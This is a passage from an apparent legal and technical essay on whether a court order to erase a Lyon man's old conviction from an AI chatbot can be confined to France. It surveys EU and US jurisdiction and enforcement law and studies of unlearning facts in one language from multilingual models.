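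### When the GDPR applies

The GDPR often applies to a company's processing wherever it happens, and people who argue for global removal sometimes take this to mean that the company must erase everywhere. Article 3 does not depend on where the machines are or, for processing tied to an EU establishment, on where the person lives. The regulation covers a company without such an establishment only if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the Union, or to monitoring their behaviour there. That condition may leave a gap because, read literally, it protects people to whom the company offers its service, and the Lyon man may never have used the chatbot.

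But Article 3 of the GDPR only determines whether the regulation applies, not in which countries a company must carry out a particular duty. In the Google search case, the Court of Justice found that the regulation applied but still limited delisting to the EU. The GDPR would also protect a teacher in Montreal who objects to what a chatbot says about her, if the company that runs it is based in Paris. If a court extended the delisting ruling to chatbots, though, she could make the company hide the information from people in Portugal but not from her own neighbours.

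In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the US Supreme Court treated the reach of a law and the reach of its remedy as separate questions. It held that an American racketeering statute could cover some crimes committed abroad, but that private claimants could sue under it only for injuries suffered in the United States.

Dan Svantesson, a law professor in Australia, made the general case for this in *Jurisdiction in 3D* (2016). Lawyers traditionally ask whether a court has power over the defendant and over the type of dispute. Svantesson adds a third dimension, the "scope of (remedial) jurisdiction", and argues that a court needs separate reasons for the geographical reach of what it orders. So on his view, a judge with excellent grounds to hear the Lyon man's claim would still need separate reasons to change the answer that someone in Chicago gets.

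The reply, found in the Canadian majority's reasoning, is that a remedy should reach as far as it must to work, so a separate inquiry adds little. This suited the case of a company that was selling goods worldwide in breach of court orders. As a general rule it is too generous to claimants, because a wider order nearly always works better. Svantesson has also proposed three requirements for exercising jurisdiction: a substantial connection to the matter, a legitimate interest in it, and a reasonable balance with other interests. The Lyon man's case easily meets the first two. Most of the disagreement is about the third, and the framework doesn't determine how much weight a French court should give a Canadian's interest in learning about an old conviction.

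### Which court can order removal of online content?

EU law also determines which courts may hear a removal request. The rules began with a newspaper libel case, *Shevill* (1995), in which the Court of Justice held that the victim could sue for all the damage where the publisher was established, or for only the local damage in each member state where the paper circulated. Lawyers call the second option the mosaic approach.

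The Court adapted this to the internet in *eDate Advertising* (2011), which resembles the Lyon case. A German who had served a prison sentence for murdering an actor wanted an Austrian website to stop naming him in reports about the crime. The Court let people in his position sue for all their damage in the country where they have their "centre of interests", usually the one where they live. They could still choose the mosaic approach.

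A court in Spain can award damages for harm in Spain, but it is harder to see how it could remove only Spain's share of a web page. *Bolagsupplysningen* (2017) raised this problem. According to Interlex's summary, an Estonian company and one of its employees sued Svensk Handel, a Swedish trade association, in Estonia. They wanted Svensk Handel to correct information about the company on the association's website, delete readers' comments and pay damages.

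The Court of Justice ruled that the claimants could not seek correction and removal in the courts of every member state where people could read the page. IPPT's *CJEU on jurisdiction regarding online publications* reports the court's reasoning that online content is in principle available everywhere, so a request to remove it is "single and indivisible" and only a court with jurisdiction over the entire damage can hear it. EU Law Radar notes that a company, like an individual, can bring such a claim where it has its centre of interests. This may be where the company does most of its business, even if its registered office is elsewhere.

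*Gtflix Tv* (2021) concerned whether a claimant had to seek damages in the same court as removal. Gtflix, a Czech producer of adult films, accused a competitor of disparaging it online and sued in France for removal, correction and compensation. SCL's *Court of Justice rules on dissemination of allegedly disparaging remarks* reports that the French courts declined to hear the removal and correction claims because Gtflix had its centre of interests in the Czech Republic and the competitor lived in Hungary. France's highest civil court then asked whether Gtflix could still claim in France for its losses there.

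The Court of Justice said a French court could rule on damage suffered in France, provided people there could see the comments. Buzzoni (2022), in *CJEU Adds a New Piece to the ‘Mosaic’ in Gtflix Tv*, points out that this departed from the advice of the Court's Advocate General, Gerard Hogan. The law firm De Bandt explains the ruling on the basis that a court can assess local damage even if it has no power to order removal.

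| Where the claimant sues within the EU | Damages | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Where the defendant is domiciled | All | Yes |
| At the claimant's centre of interests | All | Yes |
| Elsewhere, if people there can see the content | Local damage only | No |

The idea of an indivisible request fits a change to a model's weights rather well, because the change reaches every user. It would be strange for a court in a country where only three people had asked about the Lyon man to order such a change. A court in France, where he has his centre of interests, is much better placed to order it.

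The idea that a removal request is indivisible does not fit filters well, because a company can filter a model's answers in one country and leave them unchanged in another. In *Bolagsupplysningen*, the Court had in mind a website operator deleting a comment. Two years later, it treated search results as something a company could hide in the EU and show elsewhere. Whether a removal request is indivisible seems to depend on what the claimant wants changed. By analogy, a court with jurisdiction only over local damage might be able to order a local filter, but the Court of Justice has not said so.

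The "indivisible" rule in *Bolagsupplysningen* determines which court can hear a removal claim. That court may still decide that removal in the EU is enough, so the case is not authority for requiring removal worldwide.

These rules also come from the Brussels I bis Regulation, which mainly concerns defendants domiciled in the EU. If the Lyon man sues the American parent company, French law determines whether the court can hear the case, and Article 14 of the Civil Code lets French nationals sue foreign defendants in France in most civil cases. If he sues an Irish subsidiary, the EU rules apply, though that subsidiary may have little control over the model's weights. He can bring a GDPR claim in France without relying on either set of rules, because Article 79 lets people sue a company in the member state where they live.

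Copyright owners have fewer options. The Court held in *Pinckney* (2013) and *Hejduk* (2015) that a court that has jurisdiction only because people in its country can see the infringing material can rule only on damage done there. GEMA therefore could not use its "centre of interests" to collect damages for the whole EU in Munich.

### Enforcement in other countries

If the man wins a civil judgment in France and the company ignores it, other EU member states must normally enforce it under Brussels I bis without examining whether it was right. One exception concerns free expression. Real Madrid and a member of its medical staff won damages in Spain from *Le Monde*, which had linked the club to a doctor accused of doping athletes. When they tried to collect in France, the Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that French courts must refuse enforcement to the extent that it would manifestly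 infringe press freedom. A chatbot company could try the same argument in Ireland, although suppressing one private person's old conviction interferes with free expression much less than a large award against a newspaper does.

Outside the EU there is no equivalent. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention commits its members to enforce many of each other's civil judgments, but it excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, which cover nearly every claim in this field. It also excludes administrative matters, which presumably include orders from the CNIL. The United States signed the convention in 2022 but is not known to have ratified it. Each country can still enforce excluded judgments under its own law, and for most AI companies the country that matters is the United States.

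The best-known American case is *Yahoo v LICRA*. In 2000 two French organisations, an anti-racism league and a Jewish students' union, sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on its American auction site. The judge ordered Yahoo to prevent this or pay 100,000 francs for each day of delay. Yahoo said it could not tell who was in France, but technical experts estimated that it could identify about 70 per cent of French users from their IP addresses, and about 90 per cent if it also asked users to declare their nationality.

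Yahoo then asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable. The judge did so in 2001, ruling that they would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. But in 2006 an appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case by six votes to five. Three of the six thought American courts had no power over the French organisations. The other three thought the dispute was premature, partly because it was unclear whether the orders required Yahoo to do anything about American users. By then Yahoo had also banned most Nazi items from its auctions, for reasons it said were unrelated to the French case.

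So the case is weaker authority than its reputation, because no appeals court ruled that the First Amendment blocked the French orders. Three judges thought it mattered whether a foreign order restricts Americans, so the Lyon man has a reason to ask for a filter that applies only in France or the EU if he expects to need an American court.

In 2017, after the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the worldwide order in *Equustek*, Google asked a federal court in California to block the order's enforcement in the United States. Equustek did not appear in court. Judge Edward Davila granted a preliminary injunction that November and made it permanent the next month. He relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people publish, and did not decide the First Amendment question.

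Google took this ruling back to British Columbia and asked the court there to lift the Canadian order, but the court refused in 2018. The American judge had decided that the order was unenforceable in the United States, but no American law stopped Google from obeying it, so Google had not shown the kind of conflict the Supreme Court of Canada required.

Davila's reasoning would probably help an AI company less, because Section 230 covers information from someone else and a chatbot composes its own answers. German courts have treated such answers as the company's own statements. If American courts agree, the company would have to rely on the First Amendment, which strongly protects accurate reports of criminal convictions. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

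Congress has legislated on one type of foreign judgment, defamation. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as the First Amendment does, or an American court would have reached the same result. R Street's *What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act* notes that Congress passed it unanimously. The Act would be a serious obstacle for someone who wins a defamation case abroad over a chatbot's invented accusation. It may not apply to the Lyon man, because he doesn't claim the statement is false. The company could answer that the Act's definition of defamation covers similar claims over speech that harmed a person's reputation, but no court is known to have applied the Act to a right to be forgotten.

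French courts often back an order with an *astreinte*, a sum the defendant owes the claimant for each breach. Courts traditionally refuse to collect penalties for foreign states, but in *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a dispute over photographs of Picasso's works, the federal appeals court for California held that an *astreinte* could count as an enforceable money judgment and not a penalty. An *astreinte* in the man's favour might therefore be easier to enforce in the United States than a fine from the CNIL, provided the underlying order survives a First Amendment challenge.

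### New American resistance

American officials have gone beyond refusing to enforce foreign orders. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to technology companies about foreign demands for censorship and weaker encryption. The 14 recipients the FTC named included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which build AI models or sell access to them, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

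The letter relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Ferguson argued that a company can deceive Americans by censoring them to satisfy a foreign power, because they don't expect it. The deception is greater, he argued, if the company doesn't prominently disclose the reason. He added that applying a foreign country's legal demands to consumers outside that country might also be unfair. He was especially concerned that companies would "simplify" compliance by applying one policy worldwide even where the foreign government had not required it.

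If a French court required removal only in France and the company changed the model's weights for everyone because that was cheaper, it would be applying a French rule to Americans by choice. The FTC would still have a difficult case. A company could disclose the change, which would weaken a claim of deception. To prove unfairness, the FTC would need to show substantial harm to consumers, and few Americans are harmed when a chatbot omits a stranger's conviction in France. A company might also claim a First Amendment right to decide what its chatbot leaves out. The letter creates no new rule, and no FTC case against an AI company on this theory is known.

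Even so, the letter gives companies an argument that Google lacked in 2018. If removing information for American users might break American law, a worldwide order could conflict with that law. A company resisting global removal can show the letter to a foreign judge, who will have to decide how much weight to give a warning that removal "might" be illegal.

The main proposal in Congress is the GRANITE Act, which Representative Michael Rulli introduced on 27 August 2026. *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026) sets out its text. Byrne is hardly neutral, since he represents 4chan, an American message board in dispute with Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and co-wrote an earlier version of the proposal for Wyoming.

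The bill would stop American courts from enforcing any foreign judgment, fine, order or demand that enforces a "foreign censorship law". A law qualifies if it would conflict with the First Amendment and also does one of three things: it has the purpose or substantial effect of restricting expression, it targets expression because of its content or the speaker's identity, or it compels disclosures that would discourage people from speaking. Americans who receive such an order could ask a federal court to declare it unenforceable, but could not claim damages. The foreign state could not claim immunity from the lawsuit.

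Byrne believes the definition would protect AI developers. It would probably cover an order to hide a true conviction, if courts accept that a chatbot's answers are protected expression. But according to Byrne, the first part of the bill mostly puts into law what American judges already do. The larger change is that companies could sue the regulator. Ofcom has invoked immunity against 4chan, according to MLex's *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says* (2025). Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void* traces the arguments about immunity up to January 2026, and no ruling is known.

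The bill would not forbid a company to obey a foreign order, so it would not create the conflict that the British Columbia court found missing in 2018. A declaration from an American judge might still influence a court that gives more weight to comity. The bill was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, when *The GRANITE Act* (Inserra, 2026) described what it "would" do. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it must be reintroduced.

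A similar bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, which the Office of Representative Warren Davidson (2026) announced on 8 September, would also prevent American agencies from helping foreign censorship investigations and bar extradition in such cases. A third bill would exclude or deport foreign officials who take part in censorship that the First Amendment would forbid in the United States. In principle, it could affect a regulator who signs a worldwide removal order. A House committee sent the bill to the full chamber in April 2026 (Congress Docket, *No Censors on our Shores Act of 2025*).

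Wyoming's House of Representatives passed its own GRANITE Act in February 2026 by 46 votes to 12, but the bill stalled in the state's Senate. It was much harsher than the federal bill; Byrne explains that a regulator who threatened a company with a fine could have owed at least $1 million or the maximum threatened fine, whichever was higher. The legislature is now working on a milder version for 2027, without the right to sue foreign regulators. R Street, a think tank that supports the federal bill, considers states the wrong level of government for such a law because the SPEECH Act worked by setting one national rule.

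American politicians use "censorship" broadly in these debates. *Senator Lee Condemns EU Sanctioning X for Refusing to Censor Americans* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2025) describes a $140 million EU fine as punishment for protecting Americans' speech, but the European Commission fined X over misleading account verification, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. A company that complies with a modest privacy order could also be accused of censorship.

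### Fines and local assets

Many removal orders can be enforced without help from American or other foreign courts, because the company has assets or business in the country that issued them. A company that breaches a person's right to erasure or disobeys a data protection authority's order can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A French court can also impose an *astreinte*, a financial penalty for not complying with its order, which can be collected from the company's bank accounts and other assets in France.

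The GRANITE Act would not change this. Alexandersson (2026), in *GRANITE ACT*, notes that most large social media companies have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, and that the EU can still enforce decisions against those subsidiaries and their assets. Byrne agrees that companies with data centres, bank accounts or employees abroad would remain exposed, and suggests they may have to consider leaving those countries. ITIF's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* says companies can currently comply, pay or limit their business in the market.

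A company with nothing to lose in a country can defy that country's regulator, as 4chan has done. It told an American court that it had no operations in the United Kingdom, according to Court Watch's *4chan and Kiwi Farms Sue the UK Over Its Age Verification Law*. Ofcom fined it £20,000 and later another £520,000, but Byrne reports that nine months of Ofcom's work produced no compliance. Most companies seem to comply. Ofcom had sent 197 demands for information to businesses with American addresses by April 2026, and Byrne counts four public refusals, all by his own clients. He infers that companies obeyed the other 193. Some may have refused quietly or negotiated, but large-scale defiance would probably have become public.

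A court can put heavy pressure on a foreign company without help from other countries, as Brazil's Supreme Federal Court did in 2024. After X refused to block certain accounts and closed its Brazilian office, Justice Alexandre de Moraes had internet providers block X throughout the country. He also froze the local accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls, and took about R$18 million from the two companies towards X's fines. X then blocked the accounts, appointed a Brazilian representative and paid what it still owed, and the service returned in October. Taking money from a sister company is contentious, and a French court might well not do it, but the block by itself shut X out of one of its largest markets.

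This leverage depends on how much the market is worth, not on how good the legal argument is. An AI company would probably obey a worldwide order from an EU court if the alternative were losing its European business, but it might leave a small country that ordered the same thing. The Lyon man would be in the weakest position against a developer that publishes a downloadable model and has no sales, staff or money in Europe. He could win in France and have nobody to enforce the judgment against, except perhaps the French businesses that use the model.

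## Can a model be made to forget in one language only?

If a French court orders a change to the model's weights but limits the order to France, compliance is technically difficult because the same weights answer users in Lyon and in Osaka. One conceivable solution is to alter the weights so that the model no longer states the man's conviction in French but still states it in other languages. No current method does this reliably. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test so far, found that removing facts in one language also removed most of them in nine others. In some experiments, forgetting stayed largely in one language, though often for reasons that would not help a company comply with such an order.

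Even if a model could be made to forget only in French, this would be a poor way to limit removal to France, because a user's language does not reliably indicate their country. The experiments are still useful because they also show whether removal in French would affect answers to questions in English or Hindi, which matters to anyone who wants global removal.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning starts with a forget set, a list of questions and answers that contain the information to remove. For the Lyon man, one entry might be the question "What was he convicted of?" with the answer "fraud". The company also assembles a retain set of questions the model should still answer, ideally on closely related topics, such as other trials in Lyon. It then trains the model further on both sets.

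Ordinary training makes the recorded answer more likely. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses this for the forget set, so each step makes the recorded answer less likely. Nothing in the method protects other knowledge. Gradient difference therefore adds the retain set. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, write its objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, as follows (in simplified notation):

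objective = −a × (error on the forget set) + b × (error on the retain set)

The settings a and b control the balance between forgetting and keeping. The first term has no lower bound, since the model can always become more wrong about the target, and training for too long can wreck the model.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the answer fades. If p is the probability that the altered model gives the answer and q is the probability that the original model gave it, NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

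(2/β) × log(1 + (p/q)^β)

where β is a setting fixed in advance. With β at 1, this quantity starts at 1.39, drops to 0.19 once the answer is ten times less likely, and drops to 0.02 at a hundred times less likely. Training gains little by going further. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), gives the model two replies to the same question and trains it to prefer one. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used a version of "I don't know" as the preferred reply and the true answer as the rejected one.

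Ideally, researchers would compare the result with a model that never trained on the forget set. Retraining a commercial model would cost far too much, so they usually take a small existing model and teach it new facts by fine-tuning, a short further round of training. They can then fine-tune a second copy without the forget set as the reference. Many of the facts come from TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each.

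It is not clear what the reference should be for removal in one language. Suppose the company retrained its model without any French text about the trial but left in one English report. The new model might learn about the conviction from that report and state it in French. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) measured this spread by teaching models facts in one language and testing them in 173 other combinations of language and script. On average, teaching raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 in the taught language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were.

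Shao and colleagues had no retrained model to use as a reference for one-language removal, for much the same reason. They present their test as one of control over access, and do not claim that a model that passes has lost the knowledge. This matters legally because a model that still gives the man's conviction in English still holds whatever produces that answer in its weights. Under the CNIL's view that weights can contain personal data, forgetting in French alone would be closer to a filter built into the weights than to erasure.

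### Forgetting that spreads

Shao and colleagues taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct facts about events after its release in July 2024, in ten languages at once: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Spanish, Swahili and Thai. They paired each fact to remove with a similar fact to keep. For example, a fact about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics could be paired with one about the closing ceremony. Of the 800 pairs, 300 tested removal in one language and 500 tested removal in all languages. The researchers used six methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, to remove the target facts with examples in a single language, then asked the model about those facts in all ten.

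The main score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far an answer shares the expected words in the same order. Before removal, answers in the languages that were supposed to keep the facts averaged 0.807. After removal, they averaged 0.179 with gradient difference, the best of the six methods at keeping those facts. The share of answers that matched the expected answer exactly fell from 76 per cent to about 12 per cent with that method.

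Scores on neighbouring facts also fell. With NPO, they fell only from 0.827 to 0.761 in the treated language, but from 0.802 to 0.327 in the other languages. A change meant to hide the Lyon man's conviction in French could therefore damage the model's English answers about other fraud trials. General tests can miss such damage. After gradient ascent, the model's accuracy on a multilingual reading test fell only from 0.809 to 0.787, while its score on neighbouring facts in the treated language fell from 0.827 to 0.078.

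These results count against regional removal, but the experiment made it harder than necessary to confine forgetting to one language. Each method received examples to forget and to keep in the treated language only, so the training did nothing to preserve the fact in other languages. A company that wanted the conviction to survive in English could put English questions about it in the retain set. Shao and colleagues did not try this. They showed that forgetting spreads when training does nothing to confine it, but not that confining it is impossible.

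Removal that was meant to reach every language spread unevenly. English answers still scored 0.519 after gradient difference removed facts in Bengali, whereas Bengali answers scored 0.009 after it removed them in English. The researchers call forgetting incomplete because scores were higher in the other languages than in the treated one. But a model they retrained without the facts scored 0.208, presumably because a wrong guess often shares a few words with the right answer. All six methods had cross-language averages below that, between 0.044 and 0.164. On average they removed too much, although most of the fact remained for some pairs of languages. A company could therefore report a low average score while its model still revealed the conviction in English.

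Removing too much can also reveal what the company removed. The researchers tested whether the probability the model gives an answer distinguishes removed facts from similar facts it was not trained on. The targeted facts were unusually likely before removal and so unusually unlikely after NPO that someone who picked the less likely of two answers would identify the removed fact about 80 per cent of the time. The CNIL's concern that a blacklist may expose who is on it therefore applies to altered weights too.

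### Forgetting that stays put

Farashah and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They taught the TOFU facts in ten languages to Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, and then removed the facts about two authors in one language at a time. The effect stayed mostly in the treated language, especially with NPO, but removal in Russian cut the probability of the right answers in English to 20% of its earlier level, and removal in English cut it in Russian to 38%. Languages with similar grammar affected each other more, but the correlation was modest (0.35 to 0.40), so a company could not rely on grammatical similarity to predict where a change would spread.

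In one example, an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, had won the Prix Goncourt. After removal in English, the model named a false prize in English but still named the Goncourt in French. After removal in French, it no longer named the prize in either language, and its French answer broke down into repeated fragments of the author's name. A single example proves little, but a French order would call for this kind of removal, and here it also affected the English answer.

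Xiang and colleagues taught models, including Qwen2.5-7B, the facts in only one language at a time. They then removed two authors in each of five languages in turn and used a second model to judge whether answers had the right meaning. The table shows how well Qwen still answered in the language it had learned the facts in, scored out of 100.

| Facts taught in | Before removal | Removed in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
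|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 86 | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 | 84 | 84 | 88 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 87 | 4 | 80 | 82 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 89 | 84 | 5 | 92 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 82 | 70 | 83 | 4 |

Removal worked almost perfectly when it was done in the language the model had learned the facts in, and usually had little effect when it was done in another language. English was the main exception. Removing Turkish-taught facts in English more than halved the model's score on them in Turkish, even though it had scored only 11 when asked about them in English.

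This result is weak evidence that a company could comply with a regional order by removing information in German while leaving English nearly intact. The model had scored just 11 in German on facts taught in English, so there was little knowledge to remove in German. The result is more relevant to claimants who want global removal. If the press covered the Lyon trial only in French, removing the conviction with English examples might leave most of that information available in French.

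Script can matter as much as language. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested unlearning on translated TOFU facts, including Hindi in both Devanagari and Latin script. A model passes their statistical test if its answers on the forget set are hard to tell apart from those of a model that never learned the facts. The table shows the results for Llama 3 with UNLEARN, a method they had developed earlier.

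| Removed in | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Spanish | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Italian | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Hindi, Devanagari | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Hindi, Latin letters | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Removal in Devanagari Hindi passed testing only in Devanagari Hindi, so it looks like forgetting in one language. But a combined score for the model's general ability in English fell from 0.62 to 0.43, and a user in Delhi who typed Hindi in Latin letters might still get the answer. Removal in Spanish or Italian, by contrast, also passed in English. The experiment did not include French, but it seems more likely to behave like Spanish than like Hindi.

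Lizzo and Heck (2026) returned to these results in October in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*. They correctly argue that passing a test in one language does not show that people can no longer get the information. However, the October paper draws on the January experiments, so it does not independently confirm them.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the explanation is how many languages the models learned the facts in. Xiang and colleagues taught facts in one language at a time, so the model learned each fact strongly in that language and weakly in the others. Shao and colleagues and Farashah and colleagues both taught the facts in every language. Their setup is probably closer to the case of a celebrity whose conviction made news around the world, while the Lyon man, with two local reports in French, is closer to the one-language case.

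But those two studies both used gradient difference and NPO on facts taught in ten languages, so teaching cannot explain why they disagree. One likely cause is the amount of material used to preserve the model's other knowledge. Farashah and colleagues removed 1 per cent of the facts and used the other 99 per cent as the retain set, while Shao and colleagues had one fact to keep for each fact to remove. The studies also used different models and stopped training at different points.

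If removal is stopped too early, it can seem confined to one language when it has barely worked even there. In one set of results in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), gradient-based removal in English left Chinese, German, Korean and Russian scores at 0.98 or higher, but the English score had fallen only to between 0.87 and 0.92. Skow and colleagues dealt with this by comparing methods only once each had closed about 95 per cent of the gap between the taught model and the reference in the treated language.

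The studies also measure forgetting differently. Farashah and colleagues report the probability of an answer per token, adjusted for length, while Shao and colleagues look at the text the model writes. A small fall in per-token probability can mean a large fall in the probability of the complete answer. If the per-token probability of a 20-token answer falls to 0.8 of its earlier level, the probability of the complete answer falls to 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1 per cent of what it was. Forgetting that seems to stay in one language when measured per token may therefore have spread a long way when measured by the text the model writes.

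The statistical test that Lizzo and Heck used penalises both insufficient and excessive forgetting. Gradient ascent fails it even in English, with a general ability score of zero, because a broken model does not resemble one that never learned the facts. On Shao and colleagues' measure, however, gradient ascent removes the target more thoroughly than any other method. Since excessive forgetting can cause a failure, failing the test in Devanagari Hindi does not prove that the fact survived there. Removal in English lowered the model's general ability in Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28, so damage to the model may explain some of the failure.

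Skow and colleagues used three methods to remove facts in the language in which the facts had been taught, then tested the other languages. On average, removal in those languages reached 64 per cent of the way to the reference model with RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of the target, 82 per cent with a variant of NPO, and 111 per cent with gradient difference, which overshot. Yet only 18, 30 and 71 per cent of the other languages, respectively, reached 90 per cent removal. These results would satisfy neither a court that wanted the fact to survive abroad, since most of it would be gone, nor one that wanted it removed everywhere, since it would still be available in dozens of languages.

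### Suppressed or erased?

A model that stops giving an answer may have lost the information, or may still contain it but no longer output it. Xiang and colleagues found good evidence that much of what seemed forgotten was only suppressed.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In the early and middle layers, the same question in English and in German produced similar internal activity. The two diverged mainly in the late layers, where the model prepares its wording. This fits the way the models answered. Telling a model to reply in the language in which it had learned the facts improved its answers. For German questions about facts learned in English, the improvement was 61 points out of 100. The model could retrieve the information when asked in German but had trouble expressing it in German.

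Unlearning left the early and middle layers largely unchanged and altered the late ones. To test whether the facts remained, the researchers removed information about a different group of authors from a copy of the original model and measured how this changed its internal activity on English questions. They then subtracted that change from the unlearned model's activity while it was answering. This restored over half of the lost score in Qwen and about 90 per cent in Google's Gemma 2, and brought back some of the facts in other languages. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

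The correction came from other authors, so it could not have carried the missing facts back into the model. Those facts must have been in the unlearned weights all along. The method is less alarming as a practical attack because it requires access to the model's internal activity, which chatbot users don't have. The researchers also computed the correction with the original model, whose owner could ask it the question directly. They tuned the strength of the correction on the removed facts to estimate the worst case.

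The distinction matters most to a court when its order concerns the weights. A model that no longer outputs the information satisfies an injunction about answers, but it may not satisfy an order to erase personal data if someone with the weights can recover the data. The same difficulty would arise under the Munich court's test in the GEMA case, which was whether training had enabled the model to generate recognisable lyrics. A company could say that its altered model no longer generates the lyrics, and GEMA could answer that a small adjustment brings them back.

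Telling a model which language to reply in does not always help a user recover a fact. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, forcing the model to answer in a different language from the question lowered the score for removed facts from 0.066 to 0.024 when removal was meant to be universal. Their model had learned each fact in all ten languages, so it could already answer most easily in the language of the question. Xiang and colleagues, by contrast, tested a model before any unlearning and asked it to reply in the one language in which it had learned to give the answers.

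### Separating a fact from its language

The best evidence that one-language forgetting is possible comes from a further experiment by Lizzo and Heck. Their method works on the weights directly. It trains a compact set of weight changes that captures the target facts, strips out whatever those changes have in common with related tasks, and subtracts the rest from the model. In the notation of their October paper, W is a layer's weights, T the changes that capture the target, and T′ the same changes after stripping:

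new W = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T

A higher α protects related knowledge better, and a lower one removes the target more forcefully.

The two researchers did this for each language and compared the results. The changes overlapped heavily, which suggests that the model represents a fact partly in a form shared by all languages and partly in forms specific to particular ones. Removing the shared part made the model forget the facts in every language while keeping most of its general ability. Removing the part specific to one language made it forget mainly in that language, modestly reduced its general ability there, and barely affected the other languages.

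This is close to what regional removal by language would need, but a company could hardly rely on it yet. Lizzo and Heck tested their own method on invented facts, and they present the comparison as a chart without a table of figures. They do not report whether a user could get around the change by asking in the treated language for a reply in another. The method also leaves the common part of the fact in the weights, so a judge who regards the weights as personal data would have to accept that the company had deliberately kept most of the information about the man's conviction.

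The same technique is more attractive for global removal, because it targets the part of the model that all languages share. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method, which finds the layers where the model's internal activity depends least on language and changes only those. Its choice of layer gave the best balance between forgetting and general ability on all three models tested.

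Another option is to remove the fact with examples in many languages. Lizzo and Heck found that training on every available language except one usually removed facts from the missing language better than training on any single other language. With this method, Meta's Llama 4 passed the test in Devanagari Hindi, which it had failed after removal in English alone. But *Knowledge Beyond Language* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that even after removal in several languages, some facts that had disappeared from one treated language still came out in an untreated one. This happened for each of the eight treated languages examined.

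Removing a fact in every language is resource-intensive, and Skow and colleagues found that it increased the damage to retained facts and to the model's writing in other languages. They therefore developed a way to choose a few languages from which the removal should spread furthest. Choosing three of six languages this way left 8 to 27 per cent less of the removed information in the untreated languages than the average choice did. Even so, when the models wrote freely, about a quarter of their answers, averaged across all six languages, still disclosed the removed fact in full, and roughly half disclosed at least part of it.

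These figures matter for how a company should prove that it has complied. The CNIL recommends that developers run their own test queries. Queries only in French could miss the conviction in English, and Hindi queries only in Devanagari could miss it in Latin letters. In one example from Skow and colleagues, removal using Hindi questions in Latin letters cut the probability of the answer from 0.538 to below 0.001 for that spelling, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in Devanagari. Wording can matter within a language too. After another removal, the right answer had a probability of 0.827 when an English request began with "Tell me", and 0.621 when a direct question gave the details in a different order. Shao and colleagues found that rewording had a much smaller effect on removed facts, at most a few points, so the risk seems to depend on the method and the model.

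### Small models and invented facts

Most of these experiments used models with between four and nine billion weights, far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots. Larger or better models may give different results. Lizzo and Heck compared Llama 3 with Llama 4, and Mistral's Mixtral with its newer Magistral, and found that removal generally carried over better to other languages in the newer model. If stronger multilingual models share more between languages, global removal may become easier and removal in French alone harder, but two pairs of models are limited evidence for a forecast.

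A more serious limit is that in nearly all the experiments, researchers added the facts by fine-tuning, typically as short questions and answers in matching translations. A real model would have learned about the Lyon man during its main training, from a couple of newspaper reports among trillions of words. Xiang and colleagues cite research suggesting that knowledge from the main training may respond differently to unlearning, and they restrict their conclusions to simple facts removed in small numbers. A conviction is a simple fact, but unlike an invented author's prize, it is linked to other people and institutions, such as the victim, the court and the man's former employer. A model that no longer answers a direct question about him might still name him when someone asks about one of those.

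Results differed for stereotypes, which models do absorb in their main training. When Farashah and colleagues trained Aya in English to answer "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions that invited a stereotype about a nationality, stereotyped answers became less common in all ten languages. The model may have learned to choose "Unknown" without losing the stereotypes. Without an extra safeguard in training, it also started to give neutral answers to unrelated questions. A habit of declining might transfer between languages more easily than the loss of a single fact. If so, a company that trained its model in French to decline questions about people's old convictions could also change the answers users get in Chicago.

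## How can a company limit removal to one country?

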